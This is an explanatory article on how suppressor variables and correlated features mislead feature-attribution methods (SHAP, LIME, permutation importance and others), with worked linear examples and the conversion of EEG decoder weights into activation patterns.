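# Suppressor variables and correlated inputs: how feature importance misleads and what decorrelation can repair

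## What a suppressor variable is

A suppressor variable is an input to a statistical model that has no relation to the quantity the model predicts but still improves the prediction. Another input mixes useful information with noise, and the suppressor contains some of the same noise, so the model can use the suppressor to subtract that noise from the other input. The psychologist Paul Horst named the effect in 1941, in research on predicting people's performance from tests.

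The effect matters again because of explainable AI (XAI), a field that builds tools to show why a model gave the output it did. Many of these tools score the inputs by importance. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested a range of them on artificial data and found that most could not tell suppressors from inputs that carry information about the answer. A doctor who takes a high score as a sign that an input is related to the disease may therefore be wrong, even if the model is excellent.

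### Terms

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a blood measurement, a test score or the brightness of a single pixel. The target is the quantity or class label that the model predicts from the features. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. With weights 2 and −1, for example, the output for features x1 and x2 is 2·x1 − x2. Regression, the usual way of choosing the weights, finds those that bring the output as close as possible to the target over a set of known cases.

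Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear trend. Statistical association is broader. Two variables are associated if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. If a variable is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has zero correlation with its square, but the two are strongly associated because the variable's value completely determines the square.

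An attribution method scores how important each feature is, either to a model as a whole or to one prediction. The simplest method is to read off the weights of a linear model. Another shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much accuracy the model loses.

### From aptitude tests to competing definitions

Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, trace the idea to Mendershausen, who in 1939 described "clearing variates", which are unrelated to the outcome but related to something that predicts it. Two years later Horst noticed the same thing in psychological prediction and, according to Tzelgov and Henik's *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), named such variables suppressors. Horst expected them to receive negative weights because they remove irrelevant variance from another predictor.

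In Horst's 1966 example, technical ability predicted how well pilots navigated. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with navigation but did correlate with technical ability. When Horst added verbal ability to the regression, it got a negative weight and the prediction improved substantially. If the technical test was written, part of each score would reflect how well the candidate read. Subtracting some of the verbal score would remove that part, leaving a score closer to the skill that navigation needs.

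Part of this pattern appears in newer data. *The Role of General and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Predicting Performance*, a 2021 analysis of three occupations, reports that verbal ability correlated −0.01 with pilots' performance, while the other four abilities correlated between 0.11 and 0.32. These correlations alone do not settle whether verbal ability would improve a joint prediction. Among navigators in the same analysis, verbal ability correlated 0.13 with performance. A variable can therefore be unrelated to one target and informative about a similar one, so whether it is a suppressor depends on the target.

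Horst defined a suppressor by its correlations, which are about zero with the target and substantial with another predictor. In 1974 Conger proposed a definition based on effect instead, under which a variable is a suppressor for another if adding it to the regression increases the other's weight. A suppressor in this sense can have any weight of its own, and it may well correlate with the target.

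When all variables are rescaled to the same spread, the regression weight of x2 is (r2 − r1·r12) / (1 − r12²), where r1 and r2 are the correlations of x1 and x2 with the target and r12 is their correlation with each other. Swapping r1 and r2 gives the weight of x1. If r2 is zero, x2 still has the weight −r1·r12 / (1 − r12²), which is not zero as long as x1 correlates with both the target and x2. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, work through five situations where x1 always correlates .44 with the target.

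| Situation | x2 with target | x1 with x2 | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | .33 | .00 | .44 | .33 |
| Redundancy | .33 | .60 | .38 | .10 |
| Classical suppression | .00 | .60 | .69 | −.41 |
| Negative suppression | .10 | .60 | .59 | −.26 |
| Reciprocal suppression | −.20 | .60 | .88 | −.73 |

Redundancy is the most common case. The features carry overlapping information about the target, so each gets a smaller weight than it would alone. In classical suppression, the case Horst described, adding x2 raises the weight of x1 from .44 to .69 and the share of the target's variation that the model accounts for from 19 to 30 percent. In negative suppression, x2 gets a negative weight even though it correlates positively with the target. The last three rows all count as suppression under Conger's definition, but only the classical case clearly fits Horst's.

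Some writers still use the term more loosely. Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* gives an example in which the second variable correlates .20 with the outcome. Pandey and Elliott count four types of suppressor, while Nickerson and Brown count three. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a paper on a causal attribution method, note that the definitions in the literature partly contradict each other. They follow earlier papers by Wilming, Haufe and colleagues in defining suppression by the causal links between variables, and they allow that a suppressor may itself carry some information about the target. In the classical sense, which is the strictest, a suppressor is a feature that has no statistical association with the target but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. This sense is also the hardest test for attribution methods, because a high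 score can't be justified by any information about the target in the feature itself.

Correlations of exactly zero are rare in real data. Pandey and Elliott report Walker's 2003 study of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. Level of education correlated .010 with salary at public institutions and .014 at private ones. Adding it to the regression raised the share of variation explained from .26 to .28 at public institutions and from .22 to .36 at private ones. Some rise is automatic, since an extra feature cannot worsen the fit to the data used to set the weights, so the .02 rise at public institutions is weak evidence of suppression, but the .14 rise at private ones is harder to explain this way.

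### The mechanism without noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the effect in its barest form, which they take from earlier work by Haufe and colleagues. The target y is +1 or −1. One instrument records the target plus a disturbance n, and a second instrument records only the disturbance:

x1 = y + n

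x2 = n

A linear model with weights 1 and −1 computes x1 − x2 = y + n − n = y. It recovers the target y without error, although x2 alone carries no information about y.

If the disturbance is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, x1 is 2 in a quarter of cases, −2 in another quarter, and 0 in the remaining half. A reading of 2 or −2 reveals the target, while a reading of 0 leaves its two values equally likely. Someone can therefore guess the target correctly 75 percent of the time from x1 alone, 50 percent of the time from x2 alone, and every time from both. In a regression on x1 alone, x1 gets a weight of 0.5 because half of its variation is disturbance. Adding x2 to the model raises that weight to 1. So x2 is a suppressor by both Horst's definition and Conger's. In real measurements, the disturbances in two features usually agree only in part, so the subtraction reduces the noise in x1 but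 doesn't eliminate it.

Wilming and colleagues' benchmark study gives an everyday example. A doctor diagnoses a disease from a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy women have a reading of 10, healthy men have a reading of 14, and the disease adds 4 in either sex. A reading of 14 alone could then come from an ill woman or a healthy man. If sex is coded as 1 for men and 0 for women, the formula (reading − 10 − 4·sex) / 4 gives 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one.

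In that formula the marker has a weight of 1/4 and sex has a weight of −1. The size of the difference depends on the units, but a clinician who read the weights as importance would rank sex above the marker, and might conclude from the minus sign that being male protects against the disease. Both conclusions are false, because the model uses sex only to correct the baseline.

### Suppressor, confounder, proxy

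Causal graphs help to keep suppressors apart from other features that complicate the reading of a model. Such a graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the example one arrow runs from the disease to the marker reading and another from sex to the marker reading:

disease → reading ← sex

No arrow joins sex and disease, and they have no common cause. The reading is a collider, a variable that two others cause.

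Learning the value of a collider makes its causes associated. Across all patients, sex and disease are unrelated, but among patients with a reading of 14, every woman is ill and every man is healthy. Either a high baseline or an illness could explain that reading. If the patient is a man, his high baseline accounts for it without any illness, which is why this effect is often called explaining away. Statisticians call the resulting association collider bias, and Martin and Haufe treat it and suppression as two aspects of the same phenomenon. The association helps prediction because it lets the model use sex, and it misleads only people who assume it holds for patients in general.

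A confounder has a different causal graph from a suppressor. Suppose age raises both the marker reading and the risk of the disease, so that arrows run from age to both. Age is then associated with the disease even without the marker reading, and it accounts for part of the association between the reading and the disease. In their two-feature analysis, Wilming and colleagues point out that attribution methods do not in practice distinguish confounders from suppressors, so a high score for a feature is compatible with either structure.

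A proxy is a feature associated with the target only through other features, and useless once those are known. Suppose the laboratory's printout puts an asterisk next to every reading above 15. The graph is a chain, disease → reading → asterisk. The asterisk is associated with the disease, but a doctor who has the reading learns nothing more from it. Sex, by contrast, is uninformative alone and becomes informative once the doctor has the reading. An attribution method that scores each feature alone will pick up the asterisk and miss sex, and one that scores what each feature adds to the rest will do the reverse.

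The arrows need not start at the target. In Horst's example, a pilot's later navigation cannot have caused an earlier test score, so some underlying talent presumably causes both, and the test score is a collider between talent and verbal ability. Kim (2019) used algorithms that infer causal graphs from data and found that classical suppressors have the same structure as instrumental variables. An instrument is related to a treatment, and to the outcome only through that treatment, so researchers can use it to estimate the treatment's causal effect. Psychologists have long recommended putting suppressors into a regression because they wanted good predictions. Specialists in causal inference want to know what would happen if somebody changed the treatment, and they warn against simply adding an instrument to a regression because doing so amplifies any bias from hidden common causes.

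### Is x2 important?

The debate on attribution methods has the same split. On the model-centred view, a feature is important if the model's output or accuracy depends on it. By that standard x2 is clearly important, because removing it in the coin-toss version lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 percent. An engineer deciding which sensor needs a backup would want to know that. Wilming and colleagues observe in the benchmark study that most attribution methods are meant, explicitly or implicitly, to measure this kind of importance.

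They themselves defend a data-centred view, on which a feature may count as important only if it is associated with the target, because of how people use importance scores. If a method highlights a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, researchers will typically discuss the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease, which is wrong if the region is a suppressor. The rule is also practical because it depends only on the data, so anyone who generates artificial data knows in advance which features may count. They offer it as a preliminary definition and a necessary condition, which does not specify how important the qualifying features are.

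Martin and Haufe object that the data-centred rule looks at one feature at a time, so it misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each is scored +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the two scores. Either coin alone leaves the target at even odds, but both together determine it. (Martin and Haufe's printed example scores the coins 0 and 1, but each coin then correlates with the product, so the argument needs +1 and −1.) A rule strict enough to exclude suppressors would also exclude both coins, leaving no important features. The coins are not suppressors, because there is no noise to remove.

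Both camps accept the equations for x1 and x2 but disagree about what a reader can justifiably conclude from the score. In practice, whoever builds a benchmark often decides whether x2 counts as important, because they need a ground-truth list of important features before they can mark any attribution method right or wrong. A method that ignores x2 fails if the list includes x2 and passes otherwise.

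## Two features, one of them only noise

In their two-feature analysis, Wilming and colleagues replace the single disturbance of the coin-toss version with a separate noise for each feature. The correlation between the two noises sets how much they share. They derive by algebra the score that each of a range of popular attribution methods gives to each feature. Because the derivation requires no sampling or training, scarce data or a badly fitted model cannot explain a non-zero score for the suppressor.

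The example is

x1 = y + n1

x2 = n2

The target y is +1 or −1 equally often. The noises n1 and n2 each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and neither depends on y. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, plot the example with these numbers, while Wilming and colleagues' own figures use somewhat smaller variances. As before, x2 alone does not help to guess y.

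### Why the best model subtracts x2

A person who knows only x1 should guess its sign, and will be right 84 percent of the time. To bring in x2, subtract some multiple k of it:

x1 − k·x2 = y + (n1 − k·n2)

In x1 − k·x2, k changes only the noise, not y. The variance of the noise is 1 − 1.6k + k², which is 1 if the model ignores x2 (k = 0) and 0.4 if it subtracts all of x2 (k = 1), as in the noise-free version. The variance is lowest, at 0.36, when k = 0.8, so the best linear model computes x1 − 0.8·x2. The sign of its output is right 95 percent of the time.

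Wilming and colleagues derive the same weights from the general theory of classification. When both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the optimal weights are the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. Here the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, and the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the weights are (5.56, −4.44). With these weights, the output is the log odds that y is +1. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so only their ratio matters. The second weight divided by the first is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation of the noises and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. Linear regression gives 0.74 and −0.59, which have the same ratio. Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, which gives 0.78 and −0.62.

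The minus sign comes from the positive correlation between the noises. If x2 is high, n1 is probably high too, so part of x1 is probably noise, and the model subtracts it. With a correlation of −0.8 the weight would be +0.8, and x2 would still have nothing to do with y. The sign describes a real relationship only among cases with the same x1, where a higher x2 makes y = −1 more likely.

Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Based on x1 alone, y = +1 is the better guess. But when x2 = 2, the noise n1 averages 1.6, which is more than the full value of x1. The optimal model's output is therefore 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and it gives y = −1 a probability of 97 percent.

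Wilming and colleagues concede that if a suppressor is also somewhat associated with the target, the correct importance score is unclear. Suppose x2 = e·y + n2, where e is the fraction of the target that x2 contains. The optimal weights are then proportional to 1 − 0.8e and e − 0.8. At e = 0.1, x2 correlates slightly positively with the target, but its weight is still strongly negative. At e = 0.8, the correlation rises to 0.62 but the weight is exactly zero, because x2 is now only a noisy proxy for x1. So neither a zero weight nor a large one shows whether a feature is informative about the target.

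### Scores taken from the model's response

Many attribution methods vary the inputs of a trained model and record how the output changes. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient for each feature is its weight, whatever the input, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores −0.8. Several methods for neural networks, including DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, reduce to the gradient when the model is linear, so they produce the same two scores.

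A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output at each value of one feature, averaged over the values the other features take across all cases in the data. For x2 it is a straight line that falls by 0.8 for every unit of x2. But a scatter plot of the model's actual outputs against x2 shows no trend. The line describes how the output would change if x2 varied independently of x1, which it does not do in this data.

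LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates artificial points around one case, fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs at those points, and reports the simple model's weights. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that if the original model is linear, these weights are on average proportional to its gradient, so x2 again gets a non-zero score. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, confirm this for the default version of the software and add that LIME ignores features that a linear model does not use. They consider both results strengths of LIME, which makes sense if importance means what the model uses. A zero score from LIME is less reliable, since *Explaining the Explainer* also shows that changing one setting can make LIME miss an important feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear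 Models* (2025) proposes the PatternLocal correction, which converts LIME's weights into scores closer to each feature's statistical relevance and so reduces the credit that suppressors get.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares a case with a baseline, such as an all-black image. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. In a linear model the gradient is constant, so feature j scores w_j·(x_j − baseline_j). With a baseline of zero, the case x1 = 1, x2 = 2 gets scores of 1 and −1.6, which add up to the output of −0.6. The suppressor's score is zero only when x2 equals its baseline. (Wilming and colleagues print an expression with squared feature values, which does not follow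 from the definition for a linear model, but their conclusion stands.)

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives the same numbers by a different method. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add, averaged over all possible orders. In SHAP the players are features and the payoff is the model's output, so the output has to be defined even when some features are absent. The usual software uses marginal expectations, filling in absent features with values from all cases, whatever the values of the features already present. For a linear model, each feature's score is then its weight times its value minus its average, with the subtraction done first. Both averages are zero here, so the scores are again 1 and −1.6.

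A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's decision. For a linear model, the shortest path to the decision boundary runs in the direction of the weights. The case x1 = 1, x2 = 2 reaches the boundary if x1 rises by 0.37 and x2 falls by 0.29, and the explanation for every other case also includes a change to x2. (These figures come from the standard projection, because the formula printed by Wilming and colleagues leads to a point off the boundary.) Lowering x2 changes the model's output but not the target. This matters most in algorithmic recourse, where people receive advice on what to change to get a different result. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of image classifiers, warns that methods which credit suppressors will systematically recommend interventions that cannot work.

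### Scores from removing or shuffling a feature

Pixel flipping, which takes its name from image research, removes a feature and measures how much worse the model predicts. The simplest way to remove a feature from a linear model is to set its weight to zero. Wilming and colleagues use weights of 0.78 for x1 and −0.62 for x2, and measure error as the average squared difference between output and target. The intact model has an error of 0.27. Removing x1 raises the error by 1.12, and removing x2 raises it by 0.39.

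Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values across cases, so the values stay realistic but no longer match the rest of their case. Shuffling x1 raises the error by 2.34 and shuffling x2 raises it by 0.78, exactly twice the figure from pixel flipping. Removing x2 only stops the model from cancelling noise, whereas shuffling it also makes the model subtract another case's noise, which adds the same amount of error again. Removing x2 lowers accuracy from 95 percent to 84 percent, while shuffling it lowers accuracy to 78 percent. The drop to 78 percent therefore overstates the value of having x2.

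Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, prove that permutation importance can be positive even when no feature helps predict the target. In their counterexample, the second feature is an exact copy of the first, neither is related to the target, and the model computes the first minus the second, which is always zero. Shuffling the first feature breaks this cancellation and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. They also show that a positive score does imply an association with the target if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same target value. The two-feature example doesn't meet this condition, because the correlation within each class is 0.8.

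Researchers also use pixel flipping to grade other attribution methods, which makes its result for x2 more consequential. They reason that removing the features a method ranks highly should hurt the model, and they call a method faithful if it passes this test. Wilming and colleagues object that many in the field treat the test as a gold standard of correctness. An attribution that gave x2 a score of zero would do worse on it, because removing x2 does hurt the model. The test is based on the model-centred view of importance, so it can't settle whether that view is right.

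### Averages over real cases

Two of the methods in the analysis give x2 exactly zero by averaging over cases that actually occur. A marginal plot, or M-plot, shows the average output among cases with a given value of a feature. Cases with x2 = 2 have an average x1 of 1.6 because of the shared noise, so their average output is 1.6 − 0.8·2 = 0. The two terms cancel at every value of x2, so the plot is flat. A partial dependence plot combines x2 = 2 with the x1 values of all cases, which average zero, so it shows −1.6 at the same point.

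*The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) proposed FIRM, which reduces the M-plot to one number, the standard deviation of its curve over the data. For the output x1 − 0.8·x2, FIRM is about 0.97 for x1 and zero for x2. Activation patterns, which measure how each feature varies with the model's output, also give x2 zero.

These zeros depend on the model being optimal. Suppose an engineer trains a model on x1 alone, so that its output is x1. Cases with x2 = 2 then have an average output of 1.6, the M-plot for x2 rises by 0.8 per unit, and FIRM gives x2 a score of 0.8 even though the model never receives it. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree when a model subtracts too little of x2. With the output x1 − 0.5·x2, the plot still rises by 0.3 per unit, and training procedures that penalise large weights tend to produce such models. M-plots and FIRM measure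 a feature's association with the output, while the data-centred view concerns its association with the target. For x2, the two agree only when the model has removed all the noise that x2 can remove.

Zien and colleagues consider it a strength that FIRM can score features the model does not use, because they want to learn about the problem through the model. A plot of the average target against x2 would be flat regardless of the model, so it could not explain why the model made its predictions.

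### Why using the correlation is not enough

Wilming and colleagues say the zeros arise because M-plots, FIRM and activation patterns all use the statistics of the data, including the correlation between features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in their own results another version of SHAP fully accounts for the correlation and still gives x2 a nonzero score. That version uses conditional expectations, filling in an absent feature only with values from cases that match the features already present.

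The calculation for the case x1 = 1, x2 = 2 needs four average outputs:

| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| x2 only | 0 |
| x1 only | 0.85 |
| Both | −0.6 |

Adding x2 first leaves the output unchanged, as in the M-plot. Adding it after x1 moves the output from 0.85 to −0.6, a change of −1.45. The average of the two changes is −0.72. The same calculation gives x1 a score of 0.12, so in this case the suppressor's score is about six times as large in magnitude as that of the only informative feature.

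The conditional score of x2 also depends on the value of x1. When x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, marginal SHAP gives x2 a score of 0 because x2 is at its average, while conditional SHAP gives it 0.33. An x1 value of 2 is high enough that some of it is probably noise, so the expected value of x2 is about 0.8. Because x2 is 0 instead, the high x1 is more likely to reflect the target, and conditional SHAP credits x2 for that information.

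Conditional SHAP can also credit a feature that the model does not use, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out for linear models in general. For the model trained on x1 alone, the case x1 = 1, x2 = 2 gets conditional scores of 0.2 for x1 and 0.8 for x2. The output depends only on x1, but x2 gets credit because knowing it helps to predict x1. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the effect as spreading credit among correlated features, with the benefit that it can reveal hidden dependencies. Here, however, most of the credit goes to a feature that the model does not use and that is unrelated to the target, so the result is not justified on either the model-centred or the data-centred view.

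Researchers have argued about the two versions of SHAP for years. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends marginal expectations on causal grounds. It distinguishes an object's properties from an algorithm's inputs, and argues that setting one input does not change the others, even when the properties are correlated. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds problems with both versions. Conditional expectations require an additional model of how the features are related. Marginal expectations require outputs for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as x1 = −3 with x2 = 2, where a complicated model may behave erratically. The linear model in the two-feature example avoids this problem because it applies the same weights everywhere. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,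 note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) sets out the common compromise of using marginal expectations to explain a model and conditional ones to explore relationships in the data. Marginal expectations work for explaining the model in this example, since marginal SHAP gives x2 a score if and only if the model uses it. Exploring the data with conditional expectations is riskier, because the conditional score of −0.72 reflects a relationship between x2 and the target among cases with the same x1, and most readers would probably assume that relationship holds generally.

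Permutation importance also has a conditional version. As Ewald and colleagues describe it, this version replaces x2 with a fresh value drawn from cases with the same x1, which keeps the correlation between the features and breaks only x2's remaining link to the target. In the two-feature example, this raises the error by about 0.45, compared with 0.78 for ordinary shuffling. The increase is smaller because the model no longer receives impossible combinations of x1 and x2, but it is still well above zero because x2 adds information once x1 is known.

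### Dividing up the explained variation

Shapley values can also divide a model's success, rather than its output, among the features. Success is usually measured by R², the share of the target's variation that the model accounts for. In the two-feature example, R² is 0.50 for x1 alone, 0 for x2 alone and 0.74 for both. Wilming and colleagues report that dividing R² this way gives x2 a value of zero, and conclude that R² is an appropriate quantity to divide in this example. Haufe, a co-author of the two-feature analysis, later observed with Martin that the result holds only for that example and under a particular approximation.

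The approximation keeps the full model's weights fixed when it computes R² for a subset of features. In linear regression on standardised features, R² equals the sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the target. x2 has zero correlation with the target, so its term is zero whatever its weight. The approximation therefore assigns the full 0.74 to x1, even when it computes R² for x1 alone, which is actually 0.50. x2 contributes the other 0.24 by allowing the model to give x1 a larger weight.

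If the analyst fits a new model for every subset, x2 adds 0 to R² when it enters first and 0.24 when it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0.12 of the total of 0.74. The remaining 0.62 goes to x1. Wilming and colleagues also calculate x2's value with refitted models, but theirs is negative. That can't be right, since adding a feature never lowers the R² of an optimally refitted model. The error arises because they put weights scaled to length 1 into a formula that requires regression weights.

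*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of importance. Marginal importance is what a feature achieves alone, conditional importance is what it adds to all the others, and Shapley importance averages what it adds over all possible subsets of the others. For x2 these are 0, 0.24 and 0.12. With only two features, Shapley importance is always the average of the other two, so a reader who sees only 0.12 can't tell whether a feature is weakly informative alone or a strong suppressor.

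Even the separate figures don't show whether a feature affects the outcome. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) imagine an exam in which doing the homework adds four points and attending a review session adds two. Students who did their homework tend to skip the session, so those who attend and those who don't both average three points, and attendance alone has no power to predict the score. Adding attendance to homework raises the predictive power from 2.25 to 3. By these figures attendance looks just like x2, which is useful for prediction only in combination with another feature. The M-plot, which is rightly flat for x2, is also flat for attendance, even though the review session does improve the score. Removing every feature with this profile from an explanation will therefore remove real influences along with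 noise.

The table below sorts the methods by whether they keep the correlation between the features. Rows marked with an asterisk are for x1 = 1, x2 = 2. Pixel flipping and both kinds of permutation importance use the weights 0.78 and −0.62, and the other scores that depend on scale use 1 and −0.8.

| Method | Keeps the correlation | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | 1 | −0.8 |
| Partial dependence (slope) | no | 1 | −0.8 |
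| LIME | no | not zero | not zero |
| Integrated gradients* | no | 1 | −1.6 |
| SHAP, marginal* | no | 1 | −1.6 |
| Counterfactual (change needed)* | no | 0.37 | −0.29 |
| Pixel flipping | no | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Permutation importance | no | 2.34 | 0.78 |
| Permutation importance, conditional | yes | 1.56 | 0.45 |
| SHAP, conditional* | yes | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Shapley values of R², refitted | yes | 0.62 | 0.12 |
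| Marginal plot | yes | rising curve | flat |
| FIRM | yes | 0.97 | 0 |

Every method that breaks the correlation gives x2 a nonzero score, but so do three that keep it, because at some step they measure what x2 adds when x1 is already known. M-plots and FIRM evaluate x2 only by itself, so they give it no importance. For the same reason, they would give no importance to either of the two coins whose product is the target.

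### Trusting only the top ranks

Looking only at the features with the highest scores does not solve the problem, because a suppressor can rank above an informative feature. Wilming and colleagues show this with a noise correlation of −0.8 and a variance of only 0.15 for x2. The weights are then about 0.44 for x1 and 0.90 for x2, so the suppressor appears twice as important as the informative feature.

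This example is weaker than it looks because it depends on the units. Zien and colleagues note that a weight can be changed at will, without affecting any prediction, by multiplying the feature by some number and dividing the weight by the same number. The suppressor has a large weight because its values are small. Analysts who compare weights normally standardise the features first, so that each has a variance of 1. The weights are then in the ratio 0.62 to 0.35, and x1 has the larger one.

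With two standardised features, the suppressor always ranks below the other feature by absolute weight, unless the two are perfectly correlated. If x2 is uncorrelated with the target, the regression formula for two features gives it a weight of −r12 times the weight of x1, where r12 is the correlation between the features and lies between −1 and 1. In the running example, r12 is 0.57 because x1 contains the target as well as noise, so the suppressor's weight is 57 percent of the size of x1's.

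That guarantee covers the model's weights but not explanations of single cases. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and marginal SHAP both give x2 the larger score whenever 0.8·x2 is larger than x1 in absolute value, as when x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. This happens in about 27 percent of cases, and a doctor reading explanations patient by patient would see the suppressor ranked first in each of them. Standardising makes no difference because the scores already take the units into account.

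With more features, the guarantee fails for the model as a whole too. Suppose ten sensors each record the target y plus the same disturbance d and a little noise of their own, and an eleventh sensor records only d. Let d have a variance of 1 and each sensor's own noise a variance of 0.01. The best model averages the ten readings, which leaves y + d and almost no other noise, and then subtracts d. Each of the ten sensors therefore gets a weight of about 0.1, and the suppressor gets about −1. Standardising raises the ten weights only to about 0.14 and leaves the suppressor's at about −1, still seven times as large in magnitude.

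Other scores rank the sensors in the same order. Shuffling one of the informative sensors raises the squared error by about 0.04, while shuffling the suppressor raises it by about 2. With refitted models, the Shapley values of R² are about 0.055 for each informative sensor and 0.45 for the suppressor. The ten informative sensors can replace one another, so the model loses almost no accuracy if one of them fails. No other sensor can replace the suppressor, and without it R² drops from nearly 1 to about 0.5.

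An engineer would be right to protect that eleventh sensor first. But a researcher who used only the top of the ranking to find sensors that respond to the target would pick the only one that does not. The ratio also grows with the number of informative sensors. With a hundred of them, each gets a weight of about 0.01 while the suppressor stays at −1, so no fixed cut-off on weight size can keep the informative sensors and exclude the suppressor.

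## Brain recordings and the difference between weights and patterns

Activation patterns, which gave x2 a score of zero in the two-feature example, come from brain research. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp. Signals from different parts of the brain mix on their way through the head, so every electrode records several sources at once, along with disturbances such as the heartbeat. A decoder is a model that predicts from a recording what a person is doing or perceiving, for example whether they are imagining moving their left or right hand. Researchers often draw a linear decoder's weights as a map of the head and assume that electrodes with large weights pick up the relevant activity.

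*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why that assumption fails. Its simplest case is the noise-free example with x1 − x2, with a heartbeat as the disturbance. The electrode that records only the heartbeat gets a weight as large as the one that also records the signal of interest. Conversely, an electrode that does record the signal may get a small weight. The paper's extreme case is a surgeon who uses such a map to decide which tissue to remove.

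Weights on time points can mislead in the same way. The most accurate way to decode whether a person has just seen a stimulus may be to subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. The earlier interval then gets a large weight, and a reader could conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus appeared.

Such weights do no harm in a brain-computer interface for paralysed patients, whose builders need only accurate output.

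### Extraction and generation

Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models from forward models. A backward model extracts the signal from the recordings using parameters called weights. A forward model describes how the signal generates the recordings, and its parameters, called the activation pattern, give the strength and sign of the signal at each electrode. A weight has to both amplify the signal and cancel noise, and its size does not show how much it does of each.

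A formula converts one into the other. Let x be the list of feature values for one case, with each feature's average subtracted, and let W be a table of weights with one column per output. The backward model computes the outputs ŝ as

ŝ = Wᵀx

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the table. The corresponding forward model is

x = Aŝ + ε

where A is the pattern and ε is the part of the recordings that the outputs do not account for. The model requires ε to be uncorrelated with ŝ. The pattern then follows in three steps:

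1. Take the covariance of both sides with ŝ. The term with ε drops out, which leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = AΣs, where Σs is the covariance matrix of the outputs.
2. Replace ŝ on the left by Wᵀx. The left side becomes ΣxW, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the features.
3. Multiply both sides by the inverse of Σs.

The result is

A = Σx W Σs⁻¹

For a model with one output, each feature's pattern value is its covariance with the output divided by the output's variance. This is the slope of the line that best predicts the feature from the output.

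In the two-feature example, x1 has a variance of 2, half from the target and half from noise. The variance of x2 is 1, and the covariance of the two features is 0.8. With weights of 1 and −0.8, the covariances with the output are

x1: 2·1 + 0.8·(−0.8) = 1.36

x2: 0.8·1 + 1·(−0.8) = 0

The output's variance is also 1.36, so the pattern is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, which equals the amount of y in each feature. The zero comes from the same cancellation that makes the M-plot for x2 flat. Wilming and colleagues derive the same zero for every noise correlation and variance in their two-feature analysis.

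Patterns and weights have the same shape if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues note that the features of real brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated.

### Simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings from an 8-by-8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, and random noise covered the whole grid. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and on each dataset trained three versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Then they compared the resulting maps with the true map of the signal.

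| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty that favours few non-zero weights | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on large weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the target | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the target | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns from all three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the weight maps had large weights in the upper right corner, where only the distractor was present. Those weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. Penalties improved the weight maps somewhat, but a penalty that favours few non-zero weights does not reliably remove suppressors, because the decoder may need them to predict well.

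The simulation was favourable to patterns because it had plenty of data and generated the recordings with the same kind of forward model that the formula assumes. It also shows that the decoder contributed little to the map, since the plain covariance of each channel with the target, which requires no decoder, did just as well.

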